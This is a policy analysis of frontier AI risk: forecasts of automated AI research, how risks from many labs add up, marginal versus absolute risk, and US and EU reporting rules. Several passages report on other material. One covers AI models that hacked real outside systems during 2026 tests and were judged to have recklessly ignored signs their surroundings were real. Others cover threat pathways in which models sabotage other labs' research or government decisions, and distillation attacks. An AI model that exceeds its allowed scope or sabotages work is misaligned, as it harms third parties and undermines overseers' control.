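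All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. One version of their main model gives a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher, while a projection based on how much faster staff say they work gives mid-2028.

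Anthropic's filing, METR's study, Cotra's analysis and the new forecasts all draw heavily on data from one company, so a planner should not count them as four independent warnings. The data could still be right, and Anthropic is a leading lab, so its progress matters even if no other lab's has accelerated.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the study as strong evidence that full automation of research is nearer, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress. A roughly twofold speed-up has not yet run into that limit, which counts against the most pessimistic views of it, but the limit could take effect later. In terms of the earlier table, Davidson is fairly confident that the yearly chance will rise for a while and much less sure that it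 will keep doubling.

The government scenarios do not contradict any of this. The OECD's set includes both a stall and an acceleration, so it is compatible with a forecast of acceleration, as are the five British scenarios. A conflict arises only when a department picks one scenario and starts spending money based on it.

### Preparing for the same date

Suppose a health ministry wants to replace the computer systems in its hospitals, which will take three years. Whether it can finish in time depends on a simple subtraction:

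latest safe start = date the danger arrives − time needed to prepare

The ministry assumes slow progress and does not expect AI-assisted attacks that the old systems cannot withstand until January 2033, so it can start as late as January 2030. A lab whose safety framework assumes automated research within a year or two might expect the same attacks in January 2029, in which case the ministry should have started in January 2026. Each plan makes sense on its own assumption, but the hospitals cannot follow both when they prepare for January 2029. They will badly need temporary protection by then if the lab is right, but buying it would waste money if the ministry is right.

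The ministry does not have to decide who is right. Suppose temporary protection, such as offline backups and practice in working on paper, costs £50 million and would prevent £400 million of losses if the attacks came early. It is worth buying if the chance of early attacks is above 50 ÷ 400, or 12.5%. An official who thinks the AI Futures Project is far too confident might still put that chance at 20%, and should then pay for the protection. The ministry should therefore consider the early case even if its chosen scenario leaves it out.

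### Dates or milestones

Companies, governments and international bodies have good reasons to use different time horizons. A lab deciding whether to release a model next month needs to know what that model can do, and a scenario for 2040 would not help much. A treaty may take years to negotiate, so diplomats have to think about systems that nobody has built. There are also good reasons to revise threat models at different speeds. If a government rewrote its risk register every 34 days, emergency planners would spend too much of their time reading it.

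That argument is weaker when one level's plan depends on something that happens at another, as the hospital plan does. The planners then need a common reference point, which could be a date or a capability milestone. Dates are easier to use, because budgets and building projects are scheduled by date, but forecasts soon become outdated. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the AI Futures Project, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50%. A national plan that adopted that estimate would have needed changing by November.

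A milestone such as "AI has doubled the pace of AI research" remains useful when its expected date moves, but it is harder to tell when it has been reached. Anthropic had to revise its definition twice in 2026 and, according to Zinner, acknowledged in November that it had sometimes recognised a significant acceleration only afterwards. Different measures can also give conflicting results for the same model. Mowshowitz calculates that one of Anthropic's internal models was only about a month's progress ahead on the company's general capability index. Yet it scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. Mowshowitz also expects labs to modify a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Governments therefore have reason not to borrow a milestone from a single company's policy. A common measure of capability would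 help, if labs can agree on one.

On balance, it seems better to share milestones and let each level add its own range of dates, which it can revise at any time. The hospital plan could keep its five-year budget and state that it assumes the pace of AI research will not double before 2030, and that officials will review the plan if a leading lab reports a doubling. The plan would then have come up for review on 10 November 2026, the day of Anthropic's filing.

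## Why acceptable risk at each company may not add up to acceptable risk overall

Suppose ten labs adopted the same definition of catastrophe, assumed the same attackers and planned for the same milestones. Each then published a report concluding that the risk from its own models was acceptable. An official who read all ten reports might reason like this:

1. Each lab keeps the risk from its own models acceptable.
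2. The total risk from AI is the sum of the labs' risks.
3. The total risk is therefore acceptable.

The argument fails even if both premises are true, because many small risks can add up to a large one. The premises are also doubtful, since a lab can misjudge its own risk and some harms come from how labs and their models affect one another.

### Adding small risks

If N labs each have a probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and the catastrophes are independent, the chance of at least one is:

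1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten labs each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1%. If the catastrophe would kill 10 million people, each lab is responsible for an expected 10,000 deaths a year, and the ten together for about 100,000. A government could reasonably tolerate the smaller figure and reject the larger one. Ten is a realistic number of labs, since GovAI counts twelve companies with safety frameworks and some other developers have none.

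Real labs differ in how careful they are. If nine labs each have a 0.1% risk and one careless lab has a 5% risk, the total risk is 5.9%. Halving the risk at all nine careful labs would lower the total only to 5.4%, while halving it at the careless lab alone would lower the total to 3.4%. An official who averaged the ten labs' reports would not see how much of the total risk comes from one lab.

### One weakness in many models

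The calculation changes if the same event can cause failures at several labs. Whatever the dependence between them, the chance of at least one catastrophe stays within these bounds:

p ≤ P(at least one) ≤ N × p

The chance of at least one catastrophe is lowest if the catastrophes always happen together and highest if they never do. For ten labs that each have a 0.1% chance of causing one, the range is 0.1% to 1%. If the labs' risks are independent, the chance is 0.996%, so dependence can lower it a lot but can hardly raise it.

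Dependence is still dangerous because it makes several catastrophes at once much more likely. If the ten labs are independent, the chance of two or more catastrophes in a year is about 1 in 22,000. If the labs always fail together, the chance of ten catastrophes in a year is 1 in 1,000. Suppose one catastrophe would kill 1,000 people, but ten at once would overwhelm the hospitals and kill 50,000. The expected toll is then about 10 deaths a year with independent labs and 50 with fully dependent ones.

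Every lab's estimate can also leave out the same shared cause. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone finds a way to bypass the safeguards on every leading model and uses it to cause a catastrophe. If each lab's 0.1% estimate covers only failures specific to that lab, the total yearly risk across ten labs is 1 − 0.99 × 0.999^10, or about 2%. Each lab's true risk would be about 1.1%, eleven times what it reported.

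Some evidence suggests that models from different labs can fail in similar ways. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an analysis on the cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is, describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of the runs, models acted against real targets on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol took the other two. The testers had turned off safeguards and deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so the results are a poor guide to how often this would happen in ordinary use.

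Labs can also make similar mistakes in their own tests. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic noticed that its models had hacked real websites during testing only after events at OpenAI prompted a review. In a letter to the company, the office of US Rep. Casar asked whether the three incidents found in that review of 141,006 test runs were the only ones.

Abilities can also spread between labs through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and gains real improvement in areas such as coding, hacking or biology. In mid-July its newest defences covered only one model, Claude Fable 5, and the company called them "not yet highly robust". If a rival copied an ability this way and released its model without safeguards, it would be unclear which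 lab's risk estimate should include the resulting harm.

### How well a lab knows its own risk

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It did not know then that one of its main safeguards was off for a large group of users. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, filters meant to block help with biological weapons failed to run from May 2025 to April 2026.

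The gap affected roughly 50,000 contractors who gave feedback on the models and whom only the contracting firms had vetted. According to ai.rud.is, the setting that turned off the filters also stopped the recording of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. So the February rating may have been right, but the company reached it without knowing about the gap.

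Outsiders have limited power to catch such errors. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the safety policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. In its May review, METR accepted the "very low" rating for automated research but not the argument for it.

Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on what a company counts as a benefit. In February, Anthropic judged that its work passed a cost-benefit test for society because continued development kept it in a position to do useful things, such as making safety practices workable and informing the world about AI. Some of that benefit comes from keeping up with rivals. If two labs each accept a risk to keep up with the other, much of the benefit cancels out, but both risks remain.

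### Adding "low" to "very low"

Anthropic's ratings are the most detailed that a lab has published on a regular schedule, so an official might start with them. The August ratings in this table come from ai.rud.is.

| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Higher than in February, but no higher than low |
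| New chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Even the changes are hard to follow. The blog describes automated research as staying at "low", but Anthropic's February table put it at "very low".

To add the ratings, an official would need to know what probabilities they stand for. Suppose "very low" meant a yearly chance below 0.1%, and "low" meant 0.1% to 1%. Ten labs rated "very low" could have a total risk from almost zero to 1%, and ten labs rated "low" could have a total from 1% to 9.6%. The official would face the same problem when combining the four threats at one lab, or when comparing one lab's "low" with another's.

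A verbal rating can also stay the same while the risk rises. Anthropic rated the misalignment risk from Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, as very low but higher than for previous models. On the invented scale, a risk could grow ninefold, from 0.01% to 0.09%, and still be "very low". Small wording errors matter too. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected a summary of Mythos 5 that gave the alignment risk as "low", although the body of the document gave it as "very low".

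Anthropic raised its misalignment rating to "low" in August, partly because it had become less sure. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose the higher rating as a precaution, and Mowshowitz agreed with that choice. The precaution is a sensible way to warn readers, but it means that two labs with the same evidence could publish different ratings if only one of them added a margin for doubt.

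The August report does contain a quantity that could be added. Anthropic defines misalignment risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that its safeguards fail to prevent. For each kind of misalignment, this is:

expected harm = chance that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards miss

If one lab's models caused an expected 200 deaths a year and another's caused 300, the expected total would be 500, even if the disasters tended to coincide. The sum would be wrong only if both labs counted the same deaths or if simultaneous disasters made each other worse. Mowshowitz accepts the definition but does not know how to calculate the sum in practice or how to use it. Anthropic itself mostly uses words such as "unlikely" and "low" in its arguments.

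### Absolute and marginal risk

Two labs can publish precise risk estimates and still be measuring different things. Absolute risk is the total risk when a given model is in use. Marginal risk is the risk the model adds beyond what people could already do without it. If criminals have a 4% yearly chance of carrying out a major attack with existing tools, and a 4.2% chance once a new model is available, the absolute risk is 4.2% and the marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points.

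Anthropic used slightly different definitions in February. It defined marginal risk as the risk its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, and absolute risk as the risk across the industry if every developer had similar models and practices. The second definition is useful to an official because it covers the whole industry, but it assumes that other developers are like Anthropic, and some may be much less careful.

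Marginal risks are especially misleading when added. Suppose two labs release equally helpful models in the same week, and the yearly chance of an attack is 1% with neither model and 5% with one or both. Each lab can correctly report that its model adds nothing to the risk, because the other model is already available. The two marginal risks add up to zero, although the releases together raised the risk by four percentage points. If each lab instead compared its model with a world with neither, both would report four points, and the sum would be twice the true increase.

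Still, marginal risk is worth considering, because withholding a model protects few people if attackers can download one that is just as good. According to the ai.rud.is analysis, this is already the case for hacking: Anthropic restricts access to Mythos 5, while models such as GLM 5.3, which the analysis rates as equally capable, are freely available. If so, a regulator who looked only at absolute risk could impose a large burden on one company for very little added safety.

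### When each release raises the baseline

Marginal risk becomes a worse guide when labs repeatedly compare new models with the latest ones from their rivals. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe starts at 1%, and each release raises it by a tenth of its current level:

| Release | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance | 1.10% | 1.21% | 1.33% | 1.46% | 1.61% | 1.77% | 1.95% | 2.14% |

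After eight releases that each raise the risk by 10%, the risk has grown from 1% to about 2.14%. Each lab can truthfully report that its own model made only a small difference. A rule that capped the risk at 1.2% would have blocked the second release, which raised it to 1.21%.

Some companies already use fixed baselines. OpenAI's biological threshold uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, and Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons uses the best AI models of 2023. Fixed baselines have the opposite weakness, because as other tools improve, a lab may have to count help from its model that attackers could now get elsewhere.

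Publishing both absolute and marginal risk would avoid most of this trouble. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from rivals' models. If the company finds that industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. If the argument from marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report.

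### Anthropic's case for separate plans

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep the absolute risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other developers did. Its new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic will keep its existing protections against biological misuse, but security at RAND's level 4 is now only a recommendation for the industry.

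Anthropic calls this a response to a collective action problem, in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. If one lab paused to improve its safeguards while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The cautious lab would also no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

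A pause by one lab can raise the overall risk if its rivals respond by taking more risks. Suppose a careful lab has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival has a 1% chance, for a total of about 1.1%. If the careful lab pauses and the rival doesn't change, the total falls to 1%. But if the rival rushes to take the lead and its risk rises to 1.5%, the total also rises to 1.5%. The pause increases the total if the rival's risk rises by more than the 0.1 percentage points that the pause removed.

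If the careful lab's own models also pose a 1% risk, the rival's risk would have to rise by about one percentage point to cancel the benefit of a pause. Anthropic's argument therefore weakens as its own models become more dangerous, which is when the old commitment to pause would have mattered most.

Critics objected mainly to the loss of that commitment. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI also worried that the company would now be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have credibly signalled danger and might have prompted governments or rivals to act. If the company instead reported that the danger was too high but justified releasing the model anyway, the report would probably attract less attention. Other companies might also use Anthropic's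 decision as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

The old commitment was weaker than many people thought. GovAI points out that the first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to allow weaker safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards that it could relax if rivals were careless, but it now starts with looser ones that it will strengthen if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead.

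Anthropic has defended the change partly on grounds of honesty, arguing that if reaching a threshold could force the company to stop work, its staff have a reason to conclude that a model has not reached it. GovAI came to find the new policy more acceptable for a similar reason. It had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought that using the exception would have tempted the company to understate its marginal risk. It also valued the new risk reports, although they still rely largely on the company's own account. But GovAI thought that if the core problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it was.

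In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Its policy also requires delays in two situations involving "highly capable" models, defined as those that cross the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic must match those measures before going ahead.

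Anthropic's announcement in November that it had met the threshold for automated research makes these commitments more pressing. But the announcement was about the company's overall progress, not a particular model, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether either commitment applies. Even if Anthropic has such a model, neither commitment would apply if a careless competitor were close behind.

### Dividing a limit among labs

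A regulator could set a risk limit for society as a whole instead of relying on each lab's idea of acceptable risk. Touzet and colleagues sketch a scheme in which developers would model the risks of their systems, taking account of how events depend on one another, and independent experts would audit the results. Regulators would then decide whether a company may release a system by comparing the modelled risk with a limit set in advance. Touzet and colleagues leave the choice of limit to policymakers and democratic debate.

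The regulator would still have to decide how much of the limit each company may use. A limit for each release would not be enough, because a company could release eight models at 0.1% each and create a total risk of about 0.8%. A yearly limit for the whole industry would close that gap, but it has to be divided. Suppose the limit is 1% and there are three labs:

| Lab | Share of AI use | Current risk | Equal shares | Shares by use | Shares by current risk |
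|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.5% | 0.33% | 0.6% | 0.125% |
| B | 30% | 0.5% | 0.33% | 0.3% | 0.125% |
| C | 10% | 3% | 0.33% | 0.1% | 0.75% |

Equal shares are simple, but a company could split in two to claim a second share, and every new lab would force the others to become safer. Shares based on use let companies that serve more people create more risk, which gives them a reason to grow quickly. Shares based on current risk are the worst of the three because they reward lab C for being careless. Labs could also trade their shares, as companies trade permits to emit carbon dioxide, so that the labs that could reduce risk most cheaply would do so. This would depend on measuring each lab's risk reliably, and the risk of an AI catastrophe is much harder to measure than carbon dioxide emissions.

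A national regulator would also have to account for the risk from foreign labs. If labs abroad create a 0.6% risk, a country with a 1% limit has only about 0.4% left for its own. If they create 1.2%, the country has exceeded its limit before any domestic lab releases a model. Its government would face the same choice as Anthropic: restrict its own companies for little benefit, or let them go ahead because others have. The regulator would also have to reserve part of the limit for weaknesses that several labs share. If it reserved 0.3%, ten labs with equal shares would get about 0.07% each instead of 0.1%.

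### Harms that no single lab's model contains

Some dangers, such as racing, would remain even if every lab stayed within its share. Suppose each of ten labs tests its models for six months and has a 0.1% yearly risk. One lab cuts its testing to three months, which doubles its risk, and the others follow to keep up. The total rises from about 1% to 2%. Each lab may still consider 0.2% acceptable. Its threat model may accurately describe what its own system could do but leave out the pressure that made all ten labs test less.

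Systems from different companies can also make one another more dangerous. Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) treats AI risk as something that emerges from interactions between capable tools and the institutions and infrastructure around them. It uses a common formula from national security:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Suppose one company's model doubles the number of capable attackers, a second company's doubles the weak points in hospital computers, and a third's doubles the damage by slowing the emergency response. Each company, looking only at its own model, would find that it doubled the risk. Adding the three increases to the original risk gives four times that risk, but multiplying the three doublings gives eight times.

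Gradual dependence is harder to notice because no single step looks dangerous. Suppose ten suppliers each sell an AI system to a different 8% of a country's hospitals, and staff slowly forget how to work without it. Each supplier concludes that a failure would affect only 8% of hospitals. If all ten systems run on the same model, a failure in that model could affect 80%. A similar problem arises in finance when many banks react to the same event in the same way.

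A lab's threat model can cover some harm outside the company. In two of the pathways in Anthropic's February report, its models sabotage research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments. But both pathways start with a failure in one of Anthropic's own models, so they would not cover a race between careful companies or an accident caused by several systems that each worked as intended.

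A model of the whole industry could include more of these harms. In its simplest form, it would add the chance of a catastrophe from shared weaknesses (s) and from interactions between systems (r) to the labs' individual risks:

1 − (1 − s)(1 − r)(1 − p)^N

If ten labs each carry a 0.1% risk, shared weaknesses add 1% and interactions add 0.5%, the total is about 2.5%, and the labs' own estimates account for less than half of it. Racing needs different treatment because it raises the risk at several labs at once, so the model would have to describe how each lab responds to the others. Gradual dependence on AI mostly increases the damage when something fails, and an analyst could track it through the share of essential services that rely on the same few models.

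The figures for shared weaknesses and interactions would be very uncertain, and an industry model could easily seem more precise than it is. It would still be useful for identifying which assumptions matter most. In this example, halving the risk from shared weaknesses would lower the total by about as much as halving the individual risk at all ten labs. To learn whether that is true of the real industry, an analyst would need to know which components, suppliers and safety tests the labs share, and how many hospitals, banks and power companies depend on each AI model.

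## What companies, governments and international bodies tell one another

No single organisation has all the information needed to model industry-wide risk. Labs know the most about their own AI models, and intelligence services know the most about attackers. Several recent laws require labs to share some of what they know with governments, but very little requires governments to share anything in return.

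### What labs must report

Three US states have passed laws about the most capable AI models. California's SB 53 came first, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, phases in its duties over 2027 and 2028. In the European Union, developers can show they comply with the AI Act by following a code of practice, which has a chapter on safety and security. The duties it covers have applied since August 2025, and Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could start enforcing them.

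| Rule | Main documents | Who receives them | Deadline for incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework; transparency report with each new model; summaries of risk from internal use | The public; for the summaries, the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | The public; for the summaries, an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
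| Illinois's SB 315 | The same, plus a yearly independent audit | The public; the state's emergency management agency | 72 hours |
| EU code | Full safety framework; detailed report on each model | The AI Office, part of the European Commission | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

In all three states, a developer has only 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority if an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

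The summaries about internal use could be especially valuable because a lab may use a model for months before releasing it, and outsiders have almost no other way to learn about sabotage or loss of control during that time. Labs normally send these summaries every three months. California and New York keep them confidential and exempt them from public records laws, so a researcher elsewhere will probably never read one.

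Incident reports contain much less detail. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four items for the reporting form: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the same list for Illinois. These items are enough for an official to decide whether to follow up, but not to update a threat model, because the form has no field for the cause, the attacker's skill or the safeguards that failed.

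The Illinois audit could reveal more, but lawyers disagree about how much of it the public will see. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days and send it to the state. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* mentions only a "high-level summary" for the public, with a copy for the state on request. A redacted report might let readers follow the auditor's reasoning, while a summary might give only the conclusion. This won't become clear until at least 2028, when the audits begin. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) dates the duty to publish a framework from January of that year.

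### Which rules ask for scenarios

None of the three state laws requires a lab to write a scenario. Under SB 53, a framework must cover the lab's capability thresholds, safeguards and use of outside assessors, among other topics, and a large developer must summarise its catastrophic risk assessments in each transparency report. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) notes that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. A lab could therefore comply with a framework that never explains how an attack would unfold. New York could require more without passing another law, because its regulator may add reporting requirements by rule, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* points out.

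The EU code goes much further. European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commits each signatory to a sequence of steps for every systemic risk it identifies:

1. Write scenarios of how the risk could materialise.
2. Build a risk model on those scenarios, using at least state-of-the-art methods.
3. Estimate the probability and severity of the harm.
4. Decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin.
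5. Send the results to the AI Office before placing the model on the market.

In its report to the AI Office, the lab must also explain its assumptions about how people will use the model, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which its case for going ahead would no longer hold. The lab must estimate in its framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier it has reached so far. It may base that estimate partly on forecasts made jointly with other developers.

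The AI Office should therefore receive scenarios, probabilities and timelines from several labs, which is close to what an industry-wide model needs. But it may not be able to combine them, because the code lets each lab decide how many scenarios to include and in how much detail, and accepts estimates in words as well as figures. One lab could comply by describing a novice with a chatbot and calling the risk "moderate", while another could comply by describing a state programme and giving a range in euros.

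Labs and officials can still work on this together through the taskforce for the code's signatories. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that participants at its July 2026 meeting discussed how evidence from real-world use of models could support risk assessments. A common template for scenarios would be a natural next subject.

### How much of the pathway outsiders can see

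In December 2025 the nonprofit SaferAI published its assessment of twelve companies' safety frameworks. For risk modelling, Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 41%, xAI 31% and the other ten companies between 4% and 29%. Only Meta and xAI had published concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways.

Meta's framework pairs each catastrophic outcome with a threat scenario and the capabilities that would enable it. One scenario is the fully automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network, enabled by professional-level hacking ability. xAI divides the development of a biological or chemical weapon into five steps, a breakdown the assessors considered the best example in the industry. No company gave probabilities or severities for its risk models.

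A list of steps without probabilities is compatible with almost any level of risk. Suppose an attacker has to complete five steps. If the chance of completing each one, given success so far, is 50%, the attacker succeeds about 3% of the time (0.5⁵), compared with about 59% if the chance is 90% (0.9⁵). Readers who see only the list cannot tell these cases apart or identify which step a new model has made easier.

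Another part of the pathway lies outside the lab, but labs mostly track their own models. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for monitoring outside changes, such as changes in what attackers can do. Ziosi and colleagues likewise find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

A clear threat model is also weak evidence of how well a company protects against the threat. xAI came second for risk modelling but last for risk treatment, with 5%. Stelling and colleagues scored what companies promise in their frameworks and did not examine internal practice or the documents that accompany individual models. Anthropic has since begun to describe several pathways to harm in its risk reports, so outsiders can see more of its reasoning than the 2025 scores reflect.

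### What governments send back

Governments give labs new information mainly through testing. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024. Governments also test models together through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In the network's third joint exercise, the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran cybersecurity tests on AI agents, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

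Officials can use secret knowledge to test a lab's model without revealing that knowledge to the lab. If they know which skill a weapons programme usually lacks, they can design a harmless task that requires the same skill and give the lab only the score. The EU code lists such "proxy evaluations for classified materials" among the methods a lab may use. The lab learns whether its model has crossed a threshold but may not learn the reason for the threshold, which makes it harder to fix the problem or judge the next model.

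Governments can also share a carefully chosen part of what they know. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* (2025) describes work with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons. The agency gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic used the list to build a filter, without needing weapon designs from the agency or having to show it customers' conversations.

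These exchanges depend on goodwill and particular relationships. SB 53 requires California to publish an anonymised yearly report on incidents from 2027, and New York must do the same from 2028. Officials in both states may forward incident reports to other parts of government. Neither law requires the state to tell a lab which attackers to prepare for, or to warn one lab about a weakness that another has reported.

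National scenarios could fill part of the gap. The UK government wrote its five AI scenarios for its own departments, but a lab could use them, for example, to check whether its plan for responding to model theft would still work with little international cooperation. None of the four sets of rules requires this. The EU code comes closest, because signatories must take account of relevant information from the AI Office, its scientific panel and initiatives it has endorsed. If the AI Office published scenarios for this purpose, every signatory would have to consider them.

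### Secrecy at both ends

Labs may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. In California they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Governments hold back names, methods and sources. Much of this secrecy is justified because a precise account of how someone defeated a safeguard would help the next attacker.

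When labs and governments don't share what they know, neither can check its threat model against the other's, and each could miss something important even while reasoning correctly from the evidence it has. A lab may guard against lone novices when the intelligence services are watching a well-funded group. Officials may assume that a safeguard works when the lab knows that it recently failed.

Anthropic suggests a partial remedy in its June policy proposal. An independent evaluator would read the full risk report and publish a view on whether the redactions were appropriate. The public version should also lead readers to roughly the same conclusion about the level of risk as the full one. This would deal with secrecy in the labs, but governments would need something similar. For example, evaluators with security clearance could compare a lab's assumed attacker with the classified assessment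 and report only whether the two were compatible.

Often the two sides can answer a question together without exchanging their secrets. In an invented example, intelligence officials expect four attempts at a certain attack over the next two years, each with a 1% chance of success. A lab's tests suggest that its new model triples the success rate for attackers of that type. The officials can then calculate:

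- Without the model: 1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9%
- With the model: 1 − 0.97⁴ = 11.5%

On the UK's register, the risk would move into the 5–25% band. The lab had to disclose one ratio and the type of attacker it applied to, and the government did not have to disclose the number of attempts. If officials then told the lab that the national score had risen, the lab would have a reason to strengthen its safeguards.

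Similar summaries seem possible for most of what the two sides need:

| Question | Summary that could be shared | Detail to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Who might attack? | Class of attacker, and whether activity is rising | Names, locations and intelligence sources |
| How much does the model help? | Increase in success for each class of attacker | Test questions and the model's answers |
| How well do safeguards work? | Rough share of attempts that they stop | The methods that got through |
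| What future does the estimate assume? | Time period and pace of AI progress | Unannounced models and release dates |

The last row could safely be public, as could a lab's minimum for severe harm and whether its figures describe absolute or marginal risk. The other rows are better suited to confidential channels because publishing them carries some danger. For example, news that safeguards stop only 60% of attempts might encourage people to try.

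Anonymous totals protect labs less when few of them report. If three labs report a total of five serious incidents and one lab had two, its staff know that the other two had three between them. If two labs share their counts, they can work out the third's. California's yearly report will cover a small group of developers, so officials may have to leave out details that would be harmless in an industry with hundreds of companies.

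### International evidence without shared scenarios

The International AI Safety Report 2026 draws on more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It reviews published research on what AI can do, which risks it poses and how well safeguards work, but does not recommend particular policies. A ministry can use the report to check its own assumptions against the evidence. The report can describe scenarios others have written, but it does not provide a set of scenarios with fixed assumptions for countries and labs to build on.

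The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, with 40 members who serve as individuals. Its task is to assess existing research and produce a yearly summary that is relevant to policy but doesn't recommend specific policies. Its mandate excludes military uses of AI, which limits what it can contribute on state cyber attacks or an arms race. Like the safety report, the panel gives governments common evidence, but two governments could still build incompatible threat models from it.

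The OECD is closer to supplying shared scenarios. It has published a set for 2030, and its expert group on AI futures developed others that, according to OECD (2025), became a key input to a meeting of its Global Strategy Group on how the world might govern AI. Governments discussed those scenarios, but nobody had to adopt their assumptions or send results back.

### The test intrusions of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several labs disclosed that their models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four such cases. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed their models had also entered real companies' systems, as reported in CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company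 during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

Anthropic classified its models' behaviour as misaligned. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, although the company found no attempt at concealment. The incidents were one reason Anthropic gave a higher misalignment rating in August.

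Under California's law, the same events probably do not count as critical safety incidents at all. The definition has four parts:

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | Anthropic's four cases |
|---|---|
| Theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to model weights, causing death or injury | No, the models attacked other systems |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No, the damage was far too small |
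| Loss of control causing death or injury | No reported deaths or injuries |
| Deception of the developer, outside a test designed to elicit it, that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | No sign of concealment |

New York State Senate's *S. 8828* uses the same definition, so a faster deadline would have made no difference. The definition in Anthropic's June proposal is slightly broader, covering the theft of weights even if nobody is hurt, but it would also have excluded these cases. The EU code is better suited to them because signatories must consider near misses as well as serious incidents when they identify risks. They must also reassess their framework if a near miss suggests that a model's risk is no longer acceptable.

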